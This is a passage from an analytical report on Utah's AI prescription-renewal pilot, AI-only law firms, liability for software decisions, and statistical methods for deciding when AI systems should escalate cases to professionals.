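This is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure of 72% unless the two measure different things. The 2,317 presumably include people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list, while the 72% covers only cases in which the system reached a recommendation. Either way, the pilot has produced much less evidence than the number of requests suggests, and it has probably not saved doctors much work yet.

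Thirteen of the renewals that doctors reviewed raised safety concerns, and both physicians disagreed with the AI on them. If these came from the 600 or so completed renewals, the rate is at least 2%, roughly consistent with the 3% of cases in the May data that neither physician accepted. A system acting alone at that rate would issue about 2,000 such renewals in every 100,000, though not all of them would cause harm. The state said in an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the company had rated its disagreements with clinicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst.

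Doctronic has said publicly that the pilot has had no adverse events, but this is weak evidence about the system because physicians were there to stop bad renewals. At that stage, the system was still assisting doctors. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that doctors were reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to full automation soon.

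The system has had little outside scrutiny so far. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, objected early on that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since begun one, in which ten volunteer clinicians are checking the company's data. Outside testers have tried to manipulate the system and found possible weaknesses, though the state thinks its safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

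### The medical board's objections

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and look for side effects and new interactions. Without this, they wrote, patients could stay on an outdated or inferior treatment "for months or years".

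The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed physician was approving every renewal. They added that the system itself covers most of the board's list, since it must ask about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It can't adjust doses, but patients must see a clinician at regular intervals.

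The state's answer was a good reason not to stop the pilot that week, but a weaker response to the board's main concern, because the pilot is meant to reach a stage where physicians no longer approve each renewal. The state promised only that the system would have to be proven safe before that stage, and did not say what result would count as proof.

The board's position also has a weakness. Its members described how a careful doctor renews a prescription, but many renewals get less care. In busy practices, a colleague who has never met the patient may approve a long queue of requests while barely looking at the records. If Doctronic's questions are more thorough than that, patients could be better off with the software even though it is worse than the board's ideal. But nobody has compared the two, and the pilot has no comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way.

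Others have asked for changes without rejecting the idea. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to press for strong safeguards. A critic quoted in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) wanted the state to suspend the pilot and redesign it to produce usable long-term information. Since April, the state has set up a working group with the board.

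### Missing laboratory results

The most specific dispute is about what information the system has. The national database shows which medicines a patient has collected and when, but not blood pressure readings, blood tests or doctors' notes. In the ramipril case from the start of this report, Doctronic's system could therefore detect that the patient was five weeks late, and it would ask about other medicines, which might reveal the ibuprofen. But the missing blood pressure reading would come up only if the system asked about it and the patient remembered. Ramipril can also affect the kidneys and raise potassium in the blood, usually without symptoms the patient could report.

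The system is supposed to escalate doubtful cases, but a case may not look doubtful without the relevant test. Jaiswal and colleagues made this point in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The pilot's results give them some support. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, when physicians did not accept a recommended renewal, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, to confirm that it was appropriate.

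A policy memo of 6 May from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's medical record. The office decided that it should only encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and should note the reason if they declined both. It gave three main reasons:

- Other people already renew prescriptions without full records. Utah's pharmacists, for example, can supply an emergency refill from their own files, usually for 30 days.
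- The value of the data that the pilot should produce is likely to outweigh the remaining risks.
- The list of drugs already leaves out those that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The office's strongest argument is that a strict rule would exclude many of the people whom the pilot might help most, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Researchers have linked failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and a patient who can't get a renewal may stop treatment. If Doctronic kept even a small share of those people on their medicines, the benefit could outweigh the harm from quite a few poor renewals. But that benefit is still hypothetical. About three months into the pilot, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later stages.

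The comparison with pharmacists is less convincing, as the office partly admitted. An emergency refill covers a short gap when the pharmacist can't reach the doctor, and the pharmacist may know the patient. Doctronic treats long-term illness, where changes in blood tests and blood pressure matter most.

The claim about the list is hard to believe. The same memo mentions that a recent kidney test is relevant for metformin, a diabetes drug that is on the list. Levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, are also on the list, and both need blood tests for safe use. The office itself went on to propose that patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban have current laboratory values on file before a renewal, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. It also wanted flecainide, a drug for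 irregular heartbeats, taken off the list. These precautions are sensible, but they would hardly be necessary if the list had already solved the problem. The state later reported that it had removed one drug.

The percentages from May can't settle this dispute, because physicians judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a hospital's records held a dangerous test result, the system and both physicians could all have missed it and still counted as agreeing. To measure how often this happens, someone would have to obtain the full records for a sample of renewals and judge those renewals again. Until then, the pilot can't show how much the missing records matter, which weakens the office's argument about the value of its data.

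### How strong is the evidence in each case?

| | IDx-DR | MASAI | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the software decides** | Who needs an eye specialist | Which mammograms need a second reader | Whether a patient stays on a drug |
| **Main evidence** | Trial with 819 analysed patients | Randomised trial of about 106,000 women | Fewer than 600 completed renewals |
| **Standard of comparison** | Independent grading of better images | Two radiologists | The company's own physicians |
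| **Evidence on patients' health** | None from the main trial | Interval cancers | Reports of adverse events |
| **Doctor in each case during the study** | No | Yes | Yes, for at least seven months |

The evidence gets weaker as the software's task gets broader. MASAI provides the best evidence, but its software was given the least to decide, since a radiologist still read every image. IDx-DR decides alone, but it answers one question about one disease, and its makers had to show that it could do this when ordinary clinic staff took the photographs. Doctronic's system covers dozens of illnesses and has to establish without help whether something has changed. It has the least evidence, almost all of which is about agreement.

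This is partly because the two systems had different regulators. The FDA required a trial before anyone could sell IDx-DR, whereas Utah let Doctronic start and collect data as it went. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

Utah's approach is defensible up to a point. A renewal continues a treatment that a clinician has already chosen, and it would be unreasonable to require a trial of 100,000 people before software could recommend an acne cream. Some problems also appear only in real use, and the state could look for them at fairly low risk while a physician approved each renewal. The argument is much weaker once physicians stop doing so. Doctronic's results so far might justify continuing the first stage, perhaps with more patients and full records for some of them. But they are not good evidence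 that the system can safely renew apixaban or ramipril by itself, because the state's own figures show that physicians wanted more information before signing roughly one in eleven of the renewals it recommended.

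## Who answers when the system is wrong?

If a doctor renews ramipril for a patient whose kidneys are failing, and the patient ends up in hospital, the patient knows whom to blame. Suppose instead Doctronic's system renews it after physicians have stopped checking each case. The patient can still sue, but it is much less clear whom to sue, or for what.

### How a professional answers for a mistake

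A doctor's licensing board can restrict or withdraw their licence, and it can act on a pattern of careless prescribing before anyone gets hurt. An injured patient can also sue for negligence, but to win they must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused them harm. That standard is the skill and caution the law expects of a reasonable member of the profession, so doctors aren't liable for every bad result. If the patient's last kidney test was recent and normal, the doctor was probably just unlucky, but a court might well find negligence if the record had no test for three years. The doctor's insurer would then pay, and might charge more or refuse cover in future.

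Most professional mistakes never lead to a claim. A study of New York hospitals in the 1980s found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed one. A fair comparison would judge software against this imperfect system of accountability.

Still, parts of that system stop working when no professional decides the case. A company can pay damages and buy insurance, perhaps more easily than a doctor can. But it has no medical licence for a board to revoke, and insurers have few past claims to base a price on. A court would also have to choose a standard for judging the software. It could ask what a reasonable doctor or other AI systems would have done, or whether the company tested its software properly, and the answers could differ.

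### Negligence and product liability

A negligence claim depends on whether someone took reasonable care. The patient might argue, for instance, that Doctronic never tested whether its system asked about kidney disease. Under product liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the maker took reasonable care.

Suppose that in a million renewals, doctors would seriously injure 30 patients, ten of them through negligence, while a carefully tested system would seriously injure 15. (These numbers are invented.) Under negligence law, perhaps none of the 15 would get compensation, because the company wasn't careless. If a court treated every injury as the result of a defect, all 15 would. So a system that halves injuries could cut the number of payouts from ten to zero or raise it to 15.

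Fifteen payouts of $200,000 each would cost $3 per renewal, and Doctronic charges patients $4, according to Nonalgorithmic. Product liability would therefore give the company a strong reason to reduce errors. It could also make a cheap service too expensive to run, even one safer than doctors.

Product liability is less strict in practice than this example implies. American patients must prove the defect and, in many states, show that the maker could have used a safer design. American courts have often treated software as a service or as information, which puts it outside product liability. In the European Union, software will count as a product under a 2024 directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The directive also allows a court to presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

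Removing the doctor from prescribing decisions can also weaken a software maker's legal defence. In the United States, a drug company generally meets its duty to warn about a danger by warning the doctors who prescribe the drug. A company whose software prescribes the drug can't rely so easily on a doctor to pass on the warning.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

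One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but they had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, and they had to take over when the speed readings were unreliable.

People in a moral crumple zone are sometimes partly to blame. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was responsible for watching the road, but Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking and relied on one person to stay alert through hours in which almost nothing happened. Bainbridge had warned that people can't do this.

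A doctor who approves a hundred renewals a day is in a similar position. Making that doctor liable for every approval might make them more careful, but it wouldn't give them the missing kidney test or the time to look for it. The lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings have a much weaker excuse, because they could have looked the cases up.

### Who could the patient blame in Utah?

Jaiswal and colleagues, in an article summarised by Nonalgorithmic, contrast the single doctor responsible for an ordinary prescription renewal with the chain of five parties involved in Utah. For the patient with failing kidneys, the arguments over responsibility might go like this.

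| Party | Possible complaint | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctronic** | It renewed the drug without a kidney test | The patient accepted terms that limit claims |
| **Contracted doctor** | They had approved earlier renewals by the same system | They never saw this request |
| **State of Utah** | It let software prescribe | Governments are often immune from claims over such decisions |
| **Pharmacy** | It dispensed the tablets | The prescription looked valid, and the pharmacy had no test results |
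| **Patient** | They didn't mention an old kidney problem | Nobody explained that it mattered |

Doctronic is the obvious party to sue, since it built the system and collects the fee. But according to Jaiswal and colleagues, its terms of service cap damages, require individual arbitration and deny that a doctor–patient relationship exists. A malpractice claim usually depends on that relationship. Courts don't always enforce such terms. In 1963, California's Supreme Court refused to let a hospital make patients give up the right to sue for negligence as a condition of admission, though Utah courts need not follow that decision. Utah's agreement with Doctronic preserves patients' legal remedies, but this may not stop the company's contract from limiting them.

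Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Such a policy is useful because a single large claim could bankrupt a start-up, but liability insurance generally pays only what the company legally owes. If courts enforce the terms of service, the patient might get little from the policy.

Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that it is unclear whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Courts haven't settled this, she said, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet." Compulsory arbitration could leave the question unsettled, because arbitrators usually work in private and don't set precedents.

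Some of the renewals may also carry the name of a doctor who had no part in them, because the agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy provides for a "named prescriber". The state promises not to discipline these clinicians for lending their names, as long as they do nothing else and don't deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. That promise doesn't cover private lawsuits, so a named prescriber could end up in a moral crumple zone, blamed for an error they had little control over. The condition also gives doctors a reason not to check on patients, since one who phones a patient out of concern might lose the protection.

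The agreement also excuses Doctronic from the usual duty to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to them. The company has to log the system's decisions for review, but a patient who can't see the record will struggle to find out what went wrong and prove it.

The state can impose discipline by ending the agreement at any time and for any reason. This is much like the power to withdraw a licence, but it is blunt. Perrone reports that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the programme. The state has protected itself better than it has protected patients, because Doctronic must cover claims against the policy office and the licensing division that arise from the pilot.

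Mello (2026) argues in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that the pilot deserves careful analysis because many patients can't easily see a doctor, and because doctors already renew prescriptions by email as unpaid extra work. Mello does not oppose the pilot, but notes that doctors also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for preventive care. If a patient stops coming in and nobody detects their diabetes, it will be hard to find anyone who made a mistake.

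Mello also worries about scope creep. She considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low risk, but warns that approving one use of AI quickly leads to a much larger role than first intended. By June 2026, Utah had added Legion Health's psychiatric pilot, and Doctronic was in talks with Arizona and Wyoming. Each expansion raises the possible damages, and it is still unclear who would pay them.

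### A law firm with named solicitors

The chain of responsibility is much clearer at Garfield.Law, an English firm that helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), the regulator for solicitors in England and Wales, authorised it as the first law firm to provide services purely through AI. Clients upload an invoice, and the software checks whether they have a claim, drafts letters and court documents, and guides them through the small claims process. A polite reminder to the debtor costs £2 and a formal letter before legal action costs £7.50, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

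The firm's founder, the litigator Philip Young, spent eight months going through the approval process. The SRA checked how the firm would control quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. It also noted these conditions:

- The software takes a step only when the client has approved it.
- It can't propose relevant case law, where the risk of invention is high.
- Named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong.
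- The firm must have at least the minimum insurance required of every regulated law firm.

Client approval is a limited safeguard, because a plumber with an unpaid invoice can confirm the facts in a letter but may not know whether it makes the right legal argument. At launch, Young was also monitoring all the documents from live claims, but he planned to check only a risk-based sample later. Once he does, many documents will go out without a lawyer's approval, and in those cases Garfield will have replaced a solicitor's decision.

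Even then, a client who loses money because of a bad document can claim against an insured firm and report a solicitor. Young founded the firm and can change the software or stop it, so he isn't much like a pilot in a moral crumple zone. The same rule would look much less fair if a firm hired a junior solicitor to be the named person for a system that someone else controlled.

By mid-2026, clients had started more than 600 claims on Garfield and the firm had recovered or resolved over £500,000, according to company figures in Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. Garfield had also won its first reported trial, which concerned £7,000 in fees owed to a freelance consultant. Its software prepared the case, including four witness statements, but a human barrister argued it in court. These results show that clients use the service, but not how often it gives bad advice,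 and a client wrongly told to drop a claim might never learn that the advice was wrong.

A 2026 ruling on human staff may affect firms like Garfield. In England, only authorised people may carry on the conduct of litigation, which covers the formal steps in a court case. In the *Mazur* case, the Court of Appeal decided that "carrying on" litigation means directing, controlling and taking responsibility for the tasks involved (Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment*). An unqualified employee can therefore do the work as long as a solicitor remains in charge. The insurance broker Marsh explains that in some cases the solicitor may need to approve steps in advance, while in others lighter supervision is enough. It would be natural to apply the same test to software, but it is not yet clear whether courts will.

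The same regulator has authorised Lawfairy, a firm that divides the work differently. Its software uses fixed rules, rather than a language model, to assess which of more than 70 UK immigration and nationality routes a client can use. The assessment costs £149, and clients who need more help can hire a solicitor from an outside panel. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes a Swiss client whose human adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. The software identified the right category, and a solicitor then found further problems and handled the application until it was approved. This is only one case, but it shows that human advisers can make serious mistakes too.

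### Which laws say who may decide?

Legislators and scholars disagree about whether to keep some decisions for people or to let software qualify to make them.

| Approach | What it does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **California's law on insurance denials** | Only a doctor or other qualified clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary | In force since January 2025 |
| **Illinois's law on therapy** | AI may not provide therapy or make treatment decisions by itself | In force since August 2025 |
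| **US bill on prescribing** | Software could prescribe with state authorisation and FDA approval | Still in committee in April 2026 |
| **Article 14 of the EU AI Act** | Makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | Originally due in August 2026; the European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay it to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
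| **Bressman's licensing proposal** | AI systems would need a licence, as clinicians do | A proposal |

California's law lets an insurer use software to approve treatment, but a clinician has to decide on any refusal, delay or reduction. This is sensible because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment. But a clinician can comply without really deciding anything. A regulator can easily check that a doctor signed a refusal, but not whether the doctor gave the case any attention. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. (Cigna disputed the report.)

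Illinois lets therapists use AI for administration and some supporting work, but not to talk to clients as a therapist would. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000. Such a rule is reasonable for therapy, since a client may be at risk of suicide and it is hard to tell whether a single session went well. But many people can't find or afford a therapist. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, users' depression improved more than that of people on a waiting list, although researchers monitored the conversations. The law might also lead people to use general chatbots that don't claim to offer therapy, whose makers accept even less responsibility for the results.

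The federal bill would go the other way. It would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA approves it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). Representative David Schweikert, the bill's sponsor, argues that doctors need help to keep up with medical knowledge and that technology can reduce costs. Requiring both approvals would at least end the present confusion in Utah over who regulates Doctronic's system. The company considers the system part of medical practice, which states regulate, but Bressman writes in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that it meets the definition of a medical device under the FDA's own guidance. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

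The bill is too vague to be a good solution, though. It doesn't specify which drugs or settings it covers, or whether a physician must review the prescriptions. A patient harmed by a bad prescription would still have to work out whom to sue. An earlier version never left committee, and this one will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is partly a response to the problem Elish described. It covers high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems that help judges or decide on public benefits. The people who oversee these systems must be able to understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Makers therefore have to build systems that a person can supervise, rather than leave the operator to cope. But Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, and having good controls doesn't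 guarantee that people will supervise well. The article calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, yet the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial still followed bad advice.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks AI that does many parts of a clinician's job should need a licence, as clinicians do. He argues that the FDA's process suits narrow tools, such as software that reads one kind of scan, because testers can measure their performance on a limited set of tasks. A general model that interprets test results, sets doses and advises patients is more like a practitioner. He would assess its competence before it entered practice and keep monitoring it afterwards. A system could be licensed to work under supervision before being licensed to practise alone, much as junior doctors are supervised first.

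Bressman wants AI systems tested for invented facts, excessive agreement with the patient and unpredictable answers before patients depend on them, because he doesn't think passing a medical exam is enough. He also wants a national authority to set the standards, because he sees Utah's approach as a return to the nineteenth century, when American doctors had very uneven training and patients had little protection from bad doctors. His proposal would suit systems like Doctronic's better than a one-time approval, and it would let a regulator widen a system's role gradually instead of accepting or banning it outright.

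The analogy with doctors is imperfect. Because a company can replace its model at any time, the regulator would have to decide which changes require a new assessment. Losing a licence can end a doctor's career, whereas a company might just release another model. An editorial in JAMA Internal Medicine (2025) raised the further difficulties of finding regulators with enough expertise and deciding who would be responsible for a licensed system. The SRA dealt with the question of responsibility by making named solicitors answerable for Garfield's work. A medical licence for software would similarly need a named person or company with the power to stop the system and enough insurance to pay for its mistakes.

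## What oversight would replacement need?

A named solicitor and an insurance policy help a client after a mistake but do little to prevent one. If no professional decides each case, whoever runs the system has to choose a suitable task, escalate the right cases and find errors by other means.

### Which tasks are safer to hand over?

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven features of a task that matter when someone delegates it, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, whether anyone can undo it, and how much background the task requires. A professional task is safer to hand over if errors are mild, detectable and reversible, cases are stable, and the system receives the facts it needs and can recognise exceptions.

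The table applies these criteria to renewing a prescription for a statin (a drug that lowers cholesterol), checking a contract based on a company's own template, and signing an audit opinion (the auditor's formal statement on whether a company's accounts are fair).

| | Renewing a statin | Checking a standard contract | Signing an audit opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would anyone notice an error?** | Muscle pain, yes; liver damage, perhaps only from a blood test | Perhaps not until a dispute | Perhaps not until the company fails |
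| **Can anyone undo it?** | Usually, by stopping the drug | Easily before signature, rarely after | Hardly, once investors have acted on it |
| **How serious is it?** | Usually mild, occasionally dangerous | Usually limited by the contract's value | Can cost thousands of people money |
| **Are cases stable?** | Mostly | Yes, until the law or the template changes | No, companies differ and change |
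| **Do the facts reach the system?** | Past prescriptions do, blood tests may not | The text does, the business background may not | Managers may hide some of them |
| **Can it recognise exceptions?** | Known ones, if the patient mentions them | Any change to the template | Often not, because fraud is meant to look normal |

The statin is a fairly good candidate for renewal by AI. A bad renewal in Utah lasts 90 days at most, and the prescription database should show most new medicines that interact with the drug. However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that liver tests, which are relevant to statins, are not reliably available from that database.

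For the contract, the timing of review matters most. A company can let software approve contracts that match its template exactly and send any altered clause to a lawyer before anyone signs. Finding the changes doesn't require a language model, because ordinary text comparison will catch them. But text comparison won't show that the company chose the wrong template, for example because the customer will receive personal data that the standard agreement doesn't cover.

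The audit opinion is a poor candidate for replacement on every row of the table. Part of the evidence comes from the people whose honesty is in question, and investors rely on the opinion without meeting the auditor. Software can still do much of the work that supports the opinion, such as matching every invoice to a payment.

Whether the system receives the facts it needs probably deserves the most weight. An operator can make some errors easier to reverse, for instance by limiting renewals to 30 days or holding a contract overnight, but it can't easily make up for facts the system never receives, like the missing laboratory results in Utah.

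### When should the system escalate?

Even a suitable task includes cases that need a professional. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to decide. Applied to escalation, Chow's rule is to refer a case when the chance of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of a review:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the system is wrong about this case, L is the average cost of an error, and c is the cost of a review. Suppose a review costs $39, Doctronic's price for a video visit with a doctor, and a wrong statin renewal does $1,300 of harm on average. The system should escalate when the chance of error is above 3% (39 ÷ 1,300). If a wrong renewal of a blood thinner does $39,000 of harm on average, the threshold falls to 0.1%. (Both harm figures are invented.)

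The cost of a review can also differ from case to case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). This cost should include the harm of waiting, which is greater for a patient who has two tablets left and lives hours from a doctor.

This simple version assumes that the reviewer always gets the case right. If the reviewer corrects only 60% of the system's errors, the benefit of a review is 0.6 × p × L, and the statin threshold rises from 3% to 5%. Fewer cases are therefore worth reviewing when reviewers correct fewer errors.

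The rule can fail badly when the system's confidence is poorly calibrated. Suppose it reports a 1% chance of error for each of 800 statin renewals but is actually wrong in 5% of them. The rule then escalates none of them, and the 40 errors do $52,000 of harm, whereas reviewing all 800 would have cost $31,200.

Some calibration errors don't affect the decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability falls. A system that reports a 0.05% chance of error when the true chance is 2% still makes the right choice about a statin, but the wrong one about a blood thinner.

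### How well does stated confidence work?

An overconfident system may still be less confident about its doubtful cases than about its safe ones. If so, its operator can use past cases to choose a stricter confidence cut-off. If its confidence doesn't separate the two kinds of case, no cut-off will help.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 16 AI systems at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. The systems audited 750 hospital cases, answering questions such as whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and verdicts with confidence below a cut-off counted as escalated to a person. The researchers chose the cut-offs using half the cases, then used the other half to check whether the system and its reviewers would together be right at least 76% of the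 time.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate by themselves, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But meeting the target required escalating 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% with Sonnet 5, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence took only five different values, and no usable cut-off met the target without escalating every case. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A buyer who compares only accuracy could therefore choose a system that needs far more staff.

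The study's main weakness is that nobody reviewed the escalated cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed reviewers would get 90% of them right. Sonnet 5 would still have qualified with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would have needed about 81%. A target of 76% is also far too low for prescribing, and at a target of 85%, every system had to escalate more than 90% of its cases. The newest models were not in the study and may need less review.

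### Learning to defer

The simple form of Chow's rule doesn't account for how good the professional is at a particular kind of case. Learning to defer takes this into account. Developers train a model on past cases for which they have both the right answer and the professional's answer, and the model learns to hand the professional the cases where they are likely to do better than the model would.

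Suppose the system has a 90% chance of being right about each of two requests, while the doctor has a 97% chance of being right about the first and an 80% chance for the second. A rule based only on the system's confidence would treat both requests alike, whereas a model that has learned to defer would refer only the first to the doctor.

Training such a model takes many cases that professionals decided without seeing the system's output. The training also goes out of date if the professionals change, or if they lose skill because the system does most of the work.

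### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the right one. Suppose developers want the set to include the right answer at least 90% of the time. They run the model on past cases and find that it gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.3 in 90% of them. For each new case, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives "renew" 0.9 and "refer" 0.1, the set contains only "renew" and the system can act. If it gives them 0.65 and 0.35, the set contains both and the system escalates the case.

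The guarantee applies to all cases together, so the error rate can be higher among those where the system acts alone. Suppose 1,000 requests produce 600 sets with one answer, on which the system acts alone, and 400 with both possible answers. The 400 always include the right answer, so all 100 misses that the guarantee allows could fall among the 600, an error rate of one in six. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble past ones, so distribution shift can break it.

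Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied the method to language models answering medical exam questions. They deleted details essential to the answer in some questions, and added an option to abstain in some. Even accurate models often failed to abstain when they should have. Adding the option increased the models' uncertainty much more than deleting the details did. Part of that increase may be an artefact, because an extra option gives the set one more answer to include. But the small effect of the deletions is worrying, since a system should escalate when an essential fact is missing. The models were from the GPT-4.1 generation, so newer ones may do better. The method also needs the model's internal probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for its reasoning models.

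Without those probabilities, developers can use agreement between repeated answers, as Kim and colleagues did. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tested this with a small open model that gave eight answers to each medical exam question. The eight answers agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of those (13.4%).

The researchers then added two checks for unanimous answers. One measured whether the reasons behind the eight answers supported each other. The other searched for evidence against the answer and asked the model again. Across the models and question sets they tested, wrong answers changed 14% to 26.5% of the time and right ones 3.3% to 5.5%. They also used a statistical procedure that limits the error rate among the questions the system answers, which is more useful here than the conformal guarantee. With a limit of 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous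 questions, and its error rate fell from 13.4% to 9%. That is a modest improvement for leaving almost half the questions unanswered, though a stronger model would start from a lower error rate.

### Hard stops

Because a system's confidence is unreliable, some cases should go to a professional no matter how confident the system is. Developers can write ordinary rules to identify these cases. For patients on blood thinners, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed questions about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers such as ibuprofen, and planned operations. Any yes would send the request to a doctor. The office also proposed rules based on time, including a doctor's visit after about 90 days and twice a year after that, whatever the patient's answers.

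Hard stops are easy to run and audit, but they cover only dangers that someone thought of, and many depend on the patient's answers. Their false alarms also add up. If a system has ten independent stops and each wrongly catches 2% of safe patients, about 18% of safe patients will see a doctor unnecessarily. A time-based stop is often better than another question, because it can catch problems that the patient doesn't know about.

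### How large should the test be?

If a system handles n cases without a serious error, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its serious error rate is roughly 3/n. Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of no serious errors in n cases if the true rate is p, to 5% and solving for p. A clean record over 250 cases is compatible with a serious error rate of up to 1.2%, and one over 1,250 cases with a rate of up to 0.24%, or 240 serious errors in every 100,000 renewals.

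*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, used the same calculation for liver problems in 1,250 patients. The researchers expected about 16 patients to have liver problems anyway, so they added a comparison group. Utah's pilot would also need a comparison group, because some patients fall ill after any renewal.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If 250 cases are spread evenly over nine drug classes, each class has about 28, and finding no errors in one class rules out only error rates above about 10%. Reviewing 250 decisions in each class, as Medical Economics (2026) says Doctronic must, would bring the limit for each class back to 1.2%.

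To show that serious errors occur in no more than one in 10,000 cases, a company would need 30,000 cases without one. At the pace of Doctronic's pilot, that would take more than 35 years. It makes more sense to test the system on thousands of past requests with known outcomes, including many dangerous requests, before it handles any real patients.

### What a pass mark can and can't do

The first gate that the Utah Department of Commerce describes for Legion Health requires agreement above 98% in 250 cases. It allows up to four disagreements and is weak even as a test of agreement alone. The second gate requires agreement above 99% in the next 1,000 cases, which allows up to nine disagreements.

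| True agreement rate | Chance of passing the first gate | Chance of passing the second gate |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Almost zero |
| 98% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

A system that truly agrees with doctors 97% of the time has a 13% chance of passing the first gate. If its maker could try five times with new cases, the chance of at least one pass would be about 50%. The second gate is much stricter, but doctors review those cases after the prescriptions have gone out. At 97% agreement, about 30 of the 1,000 patients would get a renewal that a doctor disagreed with. The state could reduce that number by stopping the trial at the tenth disagreement, which is enough to fail the system. On average, the trial would stop after about 333 patients.

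Chatrath and colleagues use a stricter rule that requires the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed the target. In their study, GLM-5.2 and its assumed reviewers scored 76.2% against a 76% target, but the system failed because the lower limit was 72.5%. Applied to Legion's first gate, this rule would allow only one disagreement in 250 cases. It would pass a system that agrees 97% of the time less than 1% of the time, but it would also reject one that agrees 99% of the time in about 71% of tests. Making both errors rare would require testing more cases.

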